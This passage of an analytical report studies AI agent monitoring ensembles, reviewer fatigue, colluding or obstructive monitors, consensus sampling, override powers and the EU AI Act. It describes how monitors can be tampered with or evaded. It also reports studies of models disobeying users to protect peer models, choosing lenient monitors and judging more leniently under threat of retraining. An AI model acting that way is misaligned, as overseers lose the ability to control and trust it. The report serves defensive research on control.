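| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's own effect is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval included zero.

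Reviewers raise an any-can-block ensemble's miss rate when they release harmful actions that the monitors blocked. If the monitors miss a share M of harmful actions and reviewers release a share r of the harmful ones that the monitors block, the final miss rate is M + (1 − M)r. At these rates, the miss rate for the company with 309 blocks a day would rise from 10% to about 60% with the short description and 32% with the summary. Reviewers would also cut the 300 needless blocks to about 25 with the short description and 43 with the summary. The real miss rates could be higher, because a reviewer who finds that 97% of blocks are needless has good reason to expect the next one to be needless too.

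In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, spending about eight seconds on each decision. That is far better than 13.6%, but the prompts were in plain language and the overreach was common.

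Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten decisions to the person. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18 prompts. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

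Reviewers could do worse when the queue is very long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that limit was 50 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 72% with the highest risk scores let 22% through. For the 309 daily blocks, the same assumptions imply that one reviewer would recognise 38% of the harmful actions, and three reviewers sharing the queue would recognise 74%. Turan assumed this rate of decline rather than measuring it, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict how real reviewers would do.

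### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience with frequent false alarms. An intensive-care monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and other signs, and any one of them can set off an alarm, much as under the any-can-block rule. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 patients in a hospital's 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recordings and found that 88.8% were false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites rates from 86% to 99.5% in other research.

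Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded to them, but they describe a death in which a patient's monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate and nobody on the unit recalled hearing it. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Of 48 studies of alerts in the more recent *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

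Medication alerts are a closer parallel to permission prompts. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. So a high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good alerts or correctly dismissing bad ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of the 382 alerts checked against medical records (7.3%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had picked types of alert that doctors often override.

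The five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm from drugs all reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts, and that only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode about 70%.

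The right fix for ignored alerts depends on whether people are tired or the alerts are uninformative. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined 3.5 years of records from 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders for the same patient rose. But clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These associations don't come from an experiment, but they suggest that removing repeated alerts would help more than hiring extra staff. An agent system could do this by combining ten identical needless blocks into one question for the reviewer.

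An ignored block is safer than an ignored hospital alarm in one respect, because the action stays stopped until someone releases it. The danger is that reviewers release blocks by habit, and a company can't detect this from the approval rate or the queue length. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. A company could mix harmful test actions into the ordinary queue, set up so that they would not run even if a reviewer released them. If reviewers stop all of 50 such tests, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is about 6%. If the company with 309 blocks a day ran only one test for every 100 real blocks, so that reviewers don't come to expect them, it would need about 16 days to run all 50.

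## What if some monitors collude or obstruct?

The monitors and reviewers described so far make only unintentional mistakes. But an attacker could tamper with a monitor, a supplier could build one that is lenient toward the supplier's own products, or a software fault could make one flag everything. Under the any-can-block rule, a harmful action gets through only if every monitor that would normally catch it fails to block it, but a single monitor can halt harmless work.

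### Counting untrustworthy monitors

Suppose t of the n monitors under a k-of-n rule are untrustworthy and may flag any action or stay silent, whether or not the action is harmful. Assume for now that the other n − t monitors flag every harmful action and no harmless one.

- At worst, all t untrustworthy monitors stay silent about a harmful action. The system still stops it if the others can supply k flags, so n − t ≥ k.
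- At worst, all t flag a harmless action. It still runs if their flags fall short of k, so k ≥ t + 1.

Both conditions hold only if k lies between t + 1 and n − t, and such a k exists only if n ≥ 2t + 1. Trustworthy monitors must therefore be in the majority. A majority vote of three monitors works even if one of them is untrustworthy, and a majority vote of five works even if two are.

Under any-can-block (k = 1), the system stops harm even if n − 1 monitors are silent, but it can't withstand one obstructive monitor. In general, a k-of-n rule withstands n − k silent monitors or k − 1 obstructive ones. With five monitors, the options are:

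| Flags needed to block | Silent monitors withstood | Obstructive monitors withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

The count assumes that every trustworthy monitor recognises the harm. If only m monitors can recognise it, and the untrustworthy ones may be among them, the first condition becomes m − t ≥ k. When only one specialised monitor can recognise a kind of harm, that monitor can let the action run by not blocking it, even under any-can-block.

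Honest errors weaken the protection further. Take the three independent monitors from the earlier examples, which each flag 2% of harmless actions and miss 20% of harmful ones, and suppose that one of them stops working properly:

| | Any-can-block: misses | Any-can-block: needless blocks | Two-of-three: misses | Two-of-three: needless blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0.8% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 0.12% |
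| One never flags | 4% | 4% | 36% | 0.04% |
| One flags everything | 0% | 100% | 4% | 4% |

If one monitor in a two-of-three vote stays silent, the other two can still block an action, but only if both flag it. In practice, the vote therefore misses more than a third of harmful actions when one monitor is silent.

### When one monitor obstructs

Obstruction is easier to notice than a failure to block, because a block leaves a record and the people whose work it stops will complain. A harmful action that the monitors let through may go unnoticed until the damage appears. A monitor can also obstruct without being hostile. The chatbot software that Yang adapted to judge actions flagged 96% of harmless ones.

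Escalating flags to people doesn't stop a monitor from obstructing work by flagging everything. If one monitor flagged all 100,000 of a company's daily actions, reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Someone has to be able to suspend the monitor or take away its power to block actions alone. But suspending it can let through harm that only this monitor recognised. A less drastic option is to let it keep blocking hard-to-undo actions alone, and to require a second monitor's flag for the rest.

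A monitor that blocks only some harmless work is harder to judge. If its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 4%, someone may have tampered with it, or the agent may have started an unfamiliar project. Either way, the company can weigh the harm the monitor prevents against the work it blocks.

### Consensus sampling

No rule for counting flags helps if none of the monitors can recognise the harm. Some hidden messages in pictures and some planted weaknesses in long programs can't be found by inspecting the output alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the models that produce the outputs instead of judging the outputs themselves. Their method takes n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each request, a program does the following:

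1. It picks one of the n models at random and has it produce an output.
2. It computes how likely each of the n models was to produce that same output.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all n, and accepts the output with a probability equal to the result.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R failed rounds it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

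Suppose two of three models are safe. If each model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an output, the ratio is 1, so the program accepts it. If a tampered model is certain to produce an output and the other two each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the program accepts it about three times in a million.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any definition of harm, the chance of a harmful output with R rounds is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If the two safe models each produce something harmful once in a million requests, the risk over 20 rounds is at most 20 in a million, no matter how the third model behaves.

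If Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted output, the program abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Kalai and colleagues can limit this probability only when more than half of the models are safe. With t = n − s untrustworthy models, this condition is again n ≥ 2t + 1. If the developer sets s to 1, only the lowest probability any model assigns to an output counts. The limit on risk still holds, but one hostile model can force the program to abstain every time, just as one hostile monitor can block every action in an any-can-block ensemble.

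A safe majority also has to agree often enough for the program to give an answer. If the two safe models in a group of three share 20% of their probability, the program abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and at most 12% with 20. But doubling the rounds also doubles the upper limit on the risk. Language models that write long answers may share far less than 20%, since they can word the same content in many ways.

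Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. Two of their three sources were the same image model working normally, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, although with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

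This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources agreed perfectly, but the formula still gives Z = ½, so the hostile source wasted about half of all rounds. The method also covers only single outputs. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents, whose risks can build up over many steps.

### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. After R failed rounds, it goes back to the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them. The paper compares the two methods in simulations, with unsafe models built by altering the output probabilities of ordinary ones. The middle row below follows by subtraction:

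| Result | Original, unsafe minority | Variant, unsafe minority | Original, collusion | Variant, collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20% | 83% | 1% | 68% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 8% | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| No answer | 72% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The paper describes this as a large gain in safety, but its "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. The variant returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models as the original does. It avoids about eight abstentions for each extra answer from an unsafe model with an unsafe minority, and about five with collusion. That may be a good trade for a chatbot, where a missing answer is a nuisance and many answers from an unsafe model are harmless, but it would be a bad one for an agent that can delete a customer database.

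The variant's guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Its limit on risk adds the chance of needing the fallback times the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The proof treats this term as negligible because the chance of needing the fallback shrinks as R grows. But the original method abstained 72% of the time in these simulations, and the variant uses its fallback exactly when the original would abstain.

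### What makes silence pay

These calculations take the number of untrustworthy monitors as given, but economists have studied what makes a supervisor untrustworthy. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers a principal who hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on it. In its example, an engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker makes and tells the owner how many are faulty. If only the owner can reward the engineer, a fixed wage is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying.

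The result changes if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. When the owner has no other sign of quality, worker and engineer do best by reporting few faults and sharing the gain. The report is then worthless, so the owner gains nothing by hiring an engineer. The hidden reward is often something other than money. Tirole cites research on French public bodies where foremen usually sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what went on in the workshops. He argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants, rotate officials and rely on impersonal rules.

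Simply paying the supervisor to report against the agent is expensive. Suppose the agent would lose $1,000 if the supervisor reported the truth. The agent would pay the supervisor up to $1,000 to stay silent, so the principal has to offer as much for the report and keeps none of the money it recovers.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, found a cheaper solution that uses two supervisors. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one who can prove the truth and punishes the other. The agent now has to bribe both, so it can offer each at most $500. With a reward and a penalty of $600 each, a supervisor's choices pay as follows:

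| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $0 | $600 |
| Accept $500 and lie | −$100 | $500 |

Telling the truth pays more in either case, so both supervisors do it and the principal never has to pay the reward. The scheme fails if the supervisors can talk to each other and agree to lie. Repeated encounters also make collusion more likely.

Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could send the second only some of the time, after the first has reported nothing wrong. If the supervisors never know who came first, or always know, no penalty, however large, prevents collusion unless the reward exceeds what the agent stands to lose. This is because a supervisor who expects the other to take the bribe doesn't expect to be punished.

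Their solution is to tell the second supervisor only sometimes that he is second. When he is told, he knows that the first one lied and that exposing the lie will earn the reward, which the agent can't afford to outbid. If the principal sends a second supervisor half of the time and informs him half of the time, a reward of $850 and a penalty of $2,200 are enough in this example.

Incentives also have side effects. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), the same economists show that an agent facing a harsher punishment will offer a larger bribe. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) adds that a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes, so preventing all collusion may cost more than it is worth.

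A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that reforms along these lines can work. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The experiment covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Reports became more truthful, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered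 most.

### What carries over to AI monitors

In the economists' models, supervisors know the truth and can prove it, make their own decisions, and want something the agent can give them. AI monitors fit this description poorly. A deployed model normally receives no payment for a verdict, so it is more like Tirole's engineer on a fixed wage. A reward or penalty can change its behaviour only if the developer uses it in further training. Two copies of one model also tend to give the same verdict, so a developer can't count on one to expose the other.

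Another problem is that monitors can miss harmful actions by mistake. Two monitors from the earlier examples disagree on 32% of harmful actions, so penalizing whichever one didn't flag the action would mostly penalize honest errors.

The economic models apply better to the companies that supply the monitors. If the team that runs an agent also chooses and pays for its monitor, the supplier has a reason to avoid blocks that would annoy the team. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive. A company can instead assign monitors centrally and pay for them from a separate budget.

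Other safeguards work without any assumption about what a monitor wants:

- Using separate suppliers keeps one fault from affecting many monitors. If three of five monitors run on the same model, a fault in that model can make t equal to 3, and a majority vote fails.
- Restricting communication keeps the agent from influencing its monitors, as when Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier.
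- Random audits of allowed actions can expose collusion as well as honest misses.

Audits can also catch a supervisor who was paid not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a supervisor's false report about what they saw. For software monitors, a log of which checks ran on each action would help tell the two cases apart.

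### Leniency without collusion

Monitors may all fail to block a harmful action because they share an error, without having colluded. In *OSReward* (2026), models judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. Every model family leaned towards leniency, and overall the judges accepted three unfinished tasks for every finished one they rejected. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges excused violations of a rule more often when given the full set of rules than when given that rule alone. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a significant shift, nearly always towards leniency. Rewards and penalties aimed at collusion would not reduce such errors, but giving each monitor fewer rules to check might.

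Shared errors can also look like favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models, without an answer key, judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A likely reason is that judges miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

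Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated an action in a fresh conversation with how they rated it as their own earlier step. The models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, although the harm may be similar. A developer can reduce the bias by running the monitor in a separate conversation.

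The evidence that models favour their own company's products is mixed:

- *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested judges from seven companies and found no significant bias towards their own.
- In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others on a five-point scale. But judges from OpenAI and Google also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35, so the Claude models had probably done better.
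- In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Gemini scored its own answers about one point higher than two other judges did, while GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsh on theirs. Gemini was also about 0.7 points more generous than the other two overall, which may explain most of the gap.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes behaviour closer to collusion. All eight models in the study disobeyed their users' instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had told them to protect it. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents"; the models may also be imitating human behaviour in their training data. Blocking a single command doesn't threaten an agent with shutdown, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to ordinary monitoring.

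Telling a monitor about the consequences of its verdict can make it more lenient. In *Context Over Content* (2026), one judge rejected 38.7% of incorrect answers under normal conditions and 32.7% when its instructions mentioned that the judged model might be retrained. A developer can leave such information out, since a monitor doesn't need it to decide whether a command is harmful.

As with the plants in Gujarat, someone other than the agent should decide who checks its work. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose between an AI monitor and several levels of human reviewer. Most favoured the most lenient options and rarely chose the stricter human reviewers.

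## Does the power to block leave people in control?

Even a monitor that never makes a mistake can only prevent actions. The people responsible for an agent sometimes need an action to go ahead, including one that a monitor has blocked. To stay in control, they need four separate powers:

- to stop an action before it runs;
- to release an action that a monitor has blocked;
- to stop the agent altogether;
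- to change or remove a monitor.

The any-can-block rule gives every monitor the first power but doesn't specify who has the other three, which together make up human override. Two companies could run the same monitors under the same rule, yet an engineer at one could release any block with a click, while at the other only the monitors' supplier could.

Repairing damage can also require the power to release a blocked action. If an agent deletes the wrong customer records, restoring them from a backup overwrites the current table, so a monitor may block the restore as destructive. A person who can only stop actions then can't get the repair done through the agent.

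### Final blocks and releases

A company can make blocks final, let the user release them, or have the user ask an authorised second person, such as a security officer, who decides whether to release them.

If people release a share *r* of the rightly blocked actions, the miss rate rises from *M* to *M* + (1 − *M*)*r*. If they also release a share *a* of the needless blocks, the false-positive rate falls from *F* to *F*(1 − *a*).

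If blocks are final, r = a = 0. If a second person must agree to each release, and both people judge independently with the same error rates, r and a become r² and a².

For the company with 309 blocks a day, the approval rates that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured with their best display (r = 24.2% and a = 85.8%) give:

| Who can release a block | Miss rate | Harmful actions that run each day | Needless blocks that remain |
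|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 1.0 | 300 |
| The user | 32% | 3.2 | 43 |
| A second person, at the user's request | 15% | 1.5 | 79 |

If the second person approves whatever the user asks for, the last row becomes the same as the one above it, except for the added delay.

The best arrangement depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless block that nobody lifts. Ignoring the time that releases take, release by the user alone is best if the harmful action is less than about 22 times worse, and final blocks are best if it is more than about 420 times worse. Between those limits, release should also involve a second person. A needless final block can be far worse than the brief interruptions in earlier examples, because the task may fail. If it wastes an hour of an engineer's work, say $100, final blocks are best only against harms above about $42,000.

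Final blocks make most sense where r is likely to be high, as when people are in a hurry. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but those were ordinary prompts, and people may be more careful with an action that a monitor has already blocked. Final blocks also help when the user could be deceived, because the user can't release the action. For example, text planted in a web page could lead an agent to describe a data leak as a routine upload, and a user who reads only that description might well release it if allowed to.

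The objection to final blocks is that users can't appeal a mistake. A rule that stops leaks may also stop a company from moving its own data to a new supplier, even if the user can show that the move is legitimate. The developer also loses information, because releases show where people disagree with the monitor. Users may also get around the block, for example by running the command by hand. If they do this when the block was right, the miss rate rises just as it would if they had released the action.

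Many hospital record systems use a compromise called "break glass". A doctor can open a restricted record immediately by giving a reason, and someone reviews the access afterwards. This works when the prospect of review deters misuse, as it can with identifiable staff. Later review would do little about an honest mistake that destroys a database.

### Hard and soft denials in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode lets people override some blocks but not others, depending on the kind of harm. Anthropic gives the classifier two lists of things to block, written in ordinary English. One list, the soft denials, covers destructive actions such as deploying to production or overwriting a project's shared history. An exception in the settings or a sufficiently specific message from the user can override a soft denial, but neither can override a hard denial. The only built-in hard denial covers data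 exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

According to Anthropic, a user can run an action under a hard denial only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. The user therefore still makes the final decision, unless another rule forbids the action. Having to switch modes makes users less likely to override a denial in haste, but the classifier stops reviewing the agent's other actions until they switch back.

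Soft denials are easier for the user to override. Claude Code lists blocked actions in a menu. When the user marks one for retry, Claude Code tells the agent that it may try again. An approval given in conversation covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

Users can also make the classifier stricter for a session. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from uploading its changes, even if it would normally allow this. Only a later message from the user lifts the restriction, so the agent can't decide that it no longer applies. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check. Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if it drops the message, the restriction is lost. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

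Users, company administrators and Anthropic each have some control over the classifier itself. Users can add to its lists or replace the built-in ones, including the hard denial for data exfiltration. Administrators can add entries that users can't remove, but a user's exceptions can still override the company's soft denials. Anthropic describes the combination as "not a hard policy boundary" and advises companies to put absolute bans in centrally managed deny rules. The classifier ignores lists in a project's own settings files, because a contributor could otherwise use them to insert exceptions. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its servers. These arrangements leave open whether a company's monitors should be able to veto changes to themselves.

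### Handing control back

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. This gives people a say before the agent can continue past repeated blocks, but it depends on someone being there to respond.

In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code ended the process if it reached either limit with no person present. In the current version, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This suits an overnight job in which one harmless step keeps triggering the classifier, since the agent can finish everything else, but it makes the limits a weaker safeguard against an agent that persists with a harmful aim.

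Claude Code uses a timed prompt for some very destructive deletions, such as removing the user's entire home folder. In auto mode in a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond, and can press any key to stop the countdown and take longer to decide. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

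Chrome gives the user more direct control. Its browsing agent keeps a visible log of each step, and Parker writes that the user "can pause to take over or stop a task at any time". Parker describes no way to approve an action that the User Alignment Critic has rejected, but a user who takes over can carry out the step by hand. This works like releasing the blocked action, but it doesn't loosen the critic's checks on the agent. Taking over is practical for clicking a button on a web page, but much less so for running a command that changes thousands of files.

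In Chrome's agent, the planning model decides when repeated rejections should return control to the user, and Parker gives no fixed number. Claude Code's count of rejections is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the judgement of the model that the monitors are blocking.

### When stopping does harm

The case for blocking when in doubt assumes that a blocked action leaves things as they were. That is often true of a single action but may not be true in the middle of a longer task. Suppose an online shop has an agent move its customer records to a new database, in five steps:

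1. Close the shop, so that no orders arrive during the move.
2. Copy the records to the new database.
3. Connect the shop's website to the new database.
4. Reopen the shop.
5. Delete the old database.

A needless block at step 1 or 5 does little damage, but one at step 2, 3 or 4 leaves the shop closed until the agent finds another route or a person steps in. With three monitors that err independently and each flag 2% of harmless actions, the chance of this is 0.98³ × (1 − 0.98⁹), or 16%. If the shop loses $500 an hour and nobody notices for eight hours, the block costs $4,000, compared with an average of $2,000 for a miss in the earlier examples.

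The monitors could instead review the whole plan before step 1. If their error rates stayed the same, they would needlessly block 5.9% of such plans, but the shop would still be open each time. However, they could no longer react if the copying went wrong. The company can reduce that risk by adding a check after step 2 and giving the agent standing permission to reopen the shop with the old database if a monitor objects to the new one. For changes inside one database, a transaction can restore the old state automatically, since either all of the changes take effect or none do.

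Auto mode's release rule could also interrupt a migration. The classifier blocks production migrations by default, which is reasonable because Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations on a production database. But an approval normally covers only one action, so the classifier may block the second step after a user approves the first. Users can avoid this by giving standing approval for the whole migration before it starts. The classifier also treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, so it can't stop the chain partway.

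In an emergency, even blocking the first step can be dangerous. Suppose a security agent detects an intruder copying customer records and proposes to disconnect the production server. One monitor blocks this because it looks destructive, and the intruder keeps copying records while the agent waits for the block to be lifted.

The earlier calculation can show how many monitors such actions need. Suppose one in ten of the agent's emergency actions would be a mistake, and wrongly blocking an action does as much harm as wrongly allowing one. The relative weight of misses, β, is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. At that value, the first monitor in the calculation is worth having, but the second is not, because adding it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.12. If only one emergency action in 1,000 would be a mistake, even the first monitor does more harm than good. A company could therefore let the agent disconnect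 a server under a single monitor, but require approval from the full ensemble before it deletes anything.

Engineers have long dealt with systems in which stopping isn't safe. In a chemical plant, they choose what each valve does when it loses its control signal. A valve that supplies fuel usually closes, while one that supplies cooling water usually opens. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel initially still gives off heat at about 6% or 7% of full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

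The Channel Tunnel fire of 1996 is closer to a needless block. A lorry was burning on a shuttle train, and the procedure was to drive on to the exit. But a warning light indicated a different fault, and the driver followed the rule for that fault and stopped inside the tunnel. The rule was sensible for an ordinary fault, but it left the train in one of the worst places for a fire, though everyone on board survived.

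Like the valve designers, developers of AI agents can choose a safe state for each task before it begins. They also have to make sure the agent can reach that state after a block. The steps for getting there should be few, fixed and tested, because any action the monitors can't stop is a risk.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these powers a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate:

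- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The procedure has to halt the system "in a safe state". A button that simply froze the online shop's agent at step 3 would fit that requirement poorly.

Article 14 has no rule on how these powers apply to monitors. If a monitor is part of a high-risk system, its blocks are arguably output too, so people should be able to override them. A block that nobody can release would then be hard to justify unless the overseer could carry out the decision some other way. Article 14 also doesn't list a power to change or remove a monitor, so the last of the four powers depends on the company's arrangements.

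The Act adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

With two people, this is the any-can-block rule, since either can stop the action by refusing to confirm. The word "separately" matters because a second person who always follows the first adds no protection. Article 14 sets no limit on how many people an organisation may ask. If an organisation asked three people and acted once any two had confirmed, one refusal would no longer stop the action.

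The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14 from December 2027, though one that only fixes bugs in ordinary software probably would not.

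### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that under the draft, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model delegates work to other agents, they must also obey shutdown instructions and work under safety limits at least as strict as the model's own. This matters because stopping only the first model would leave the other agents running.

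The draft also contains red lines that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override, including a ban on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Only Microsoft can correct a badly drawn red line, by revising the code. A security team whose legitimate test looked like an attack would have to persuade Microsoft or use another tool.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation and plans to revise it in response. For now the code describes only intended behaviour, so it can't show how reliably a model will comply. A company that depends on shutdown still needs a way to cut off an agent's access from outside, such as cancelling its passwords, in case the model doesn't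 stop when told to.

Shutting down a model can also leave work unfinished, even if the model accepts the shutdown. If someone shut down the shop's agent between steps 1 and 4, customers would still find the shop closed. The person with authority to stop the agent therefore needs the access and knowledge to reopen the shop.

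## Does a group of vetoes resist change, including change to itself?

Teams that run an agent sometimes need to change its monitors as well as its work. If each monitor, or each team that owns one, can block such a change, the system may stay the same even when most of the people responsible for it want to improve it.

To see why, treat the monitors as a committee that leaves the present state only if no member objects. Suppose two teams have to agree on how a company's servers keep logs. They have three options:

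- A: keep logs for 90 days, encrypted;
- A−: keep logs for 90 days, unencrypted;
- B: delete logs after a week.

The privacy team ranks B first, then A, then A−. The security team needs old logs to investigate break-ins, so it ranks A first, then A−, then B.

If the company starts with A−, both teams agree to encrypt the logs, and the company moves to A. It stays there because the security team objects to B. If the company starts with B, it stays there because the privacy team objects to A− and A. The final policy therefore depends on where the company starts, even though the teams and their rankings are the same.

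### Incomplete preferences

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the theory. The two teams, taken as a group, violate it because they prefer A to A− but have no preference between B and either of the others.

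This is different from indifference. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that if an agent is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one settles the choice. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The teams have one too, since improving A− to A doesn't settle the choice between that option and B.

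A group like this has a useful property. Each team objects to any move that it ranks below the present state, so no series of accepted moves can leave any team worse off by its own ranking. Majority voting gives no such guarantee. Suppose three teams vote on four options:

| Team | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| First | A, A−, B, C |
| Second | B, C, A, A− |
| Third | C, A, A−, B |

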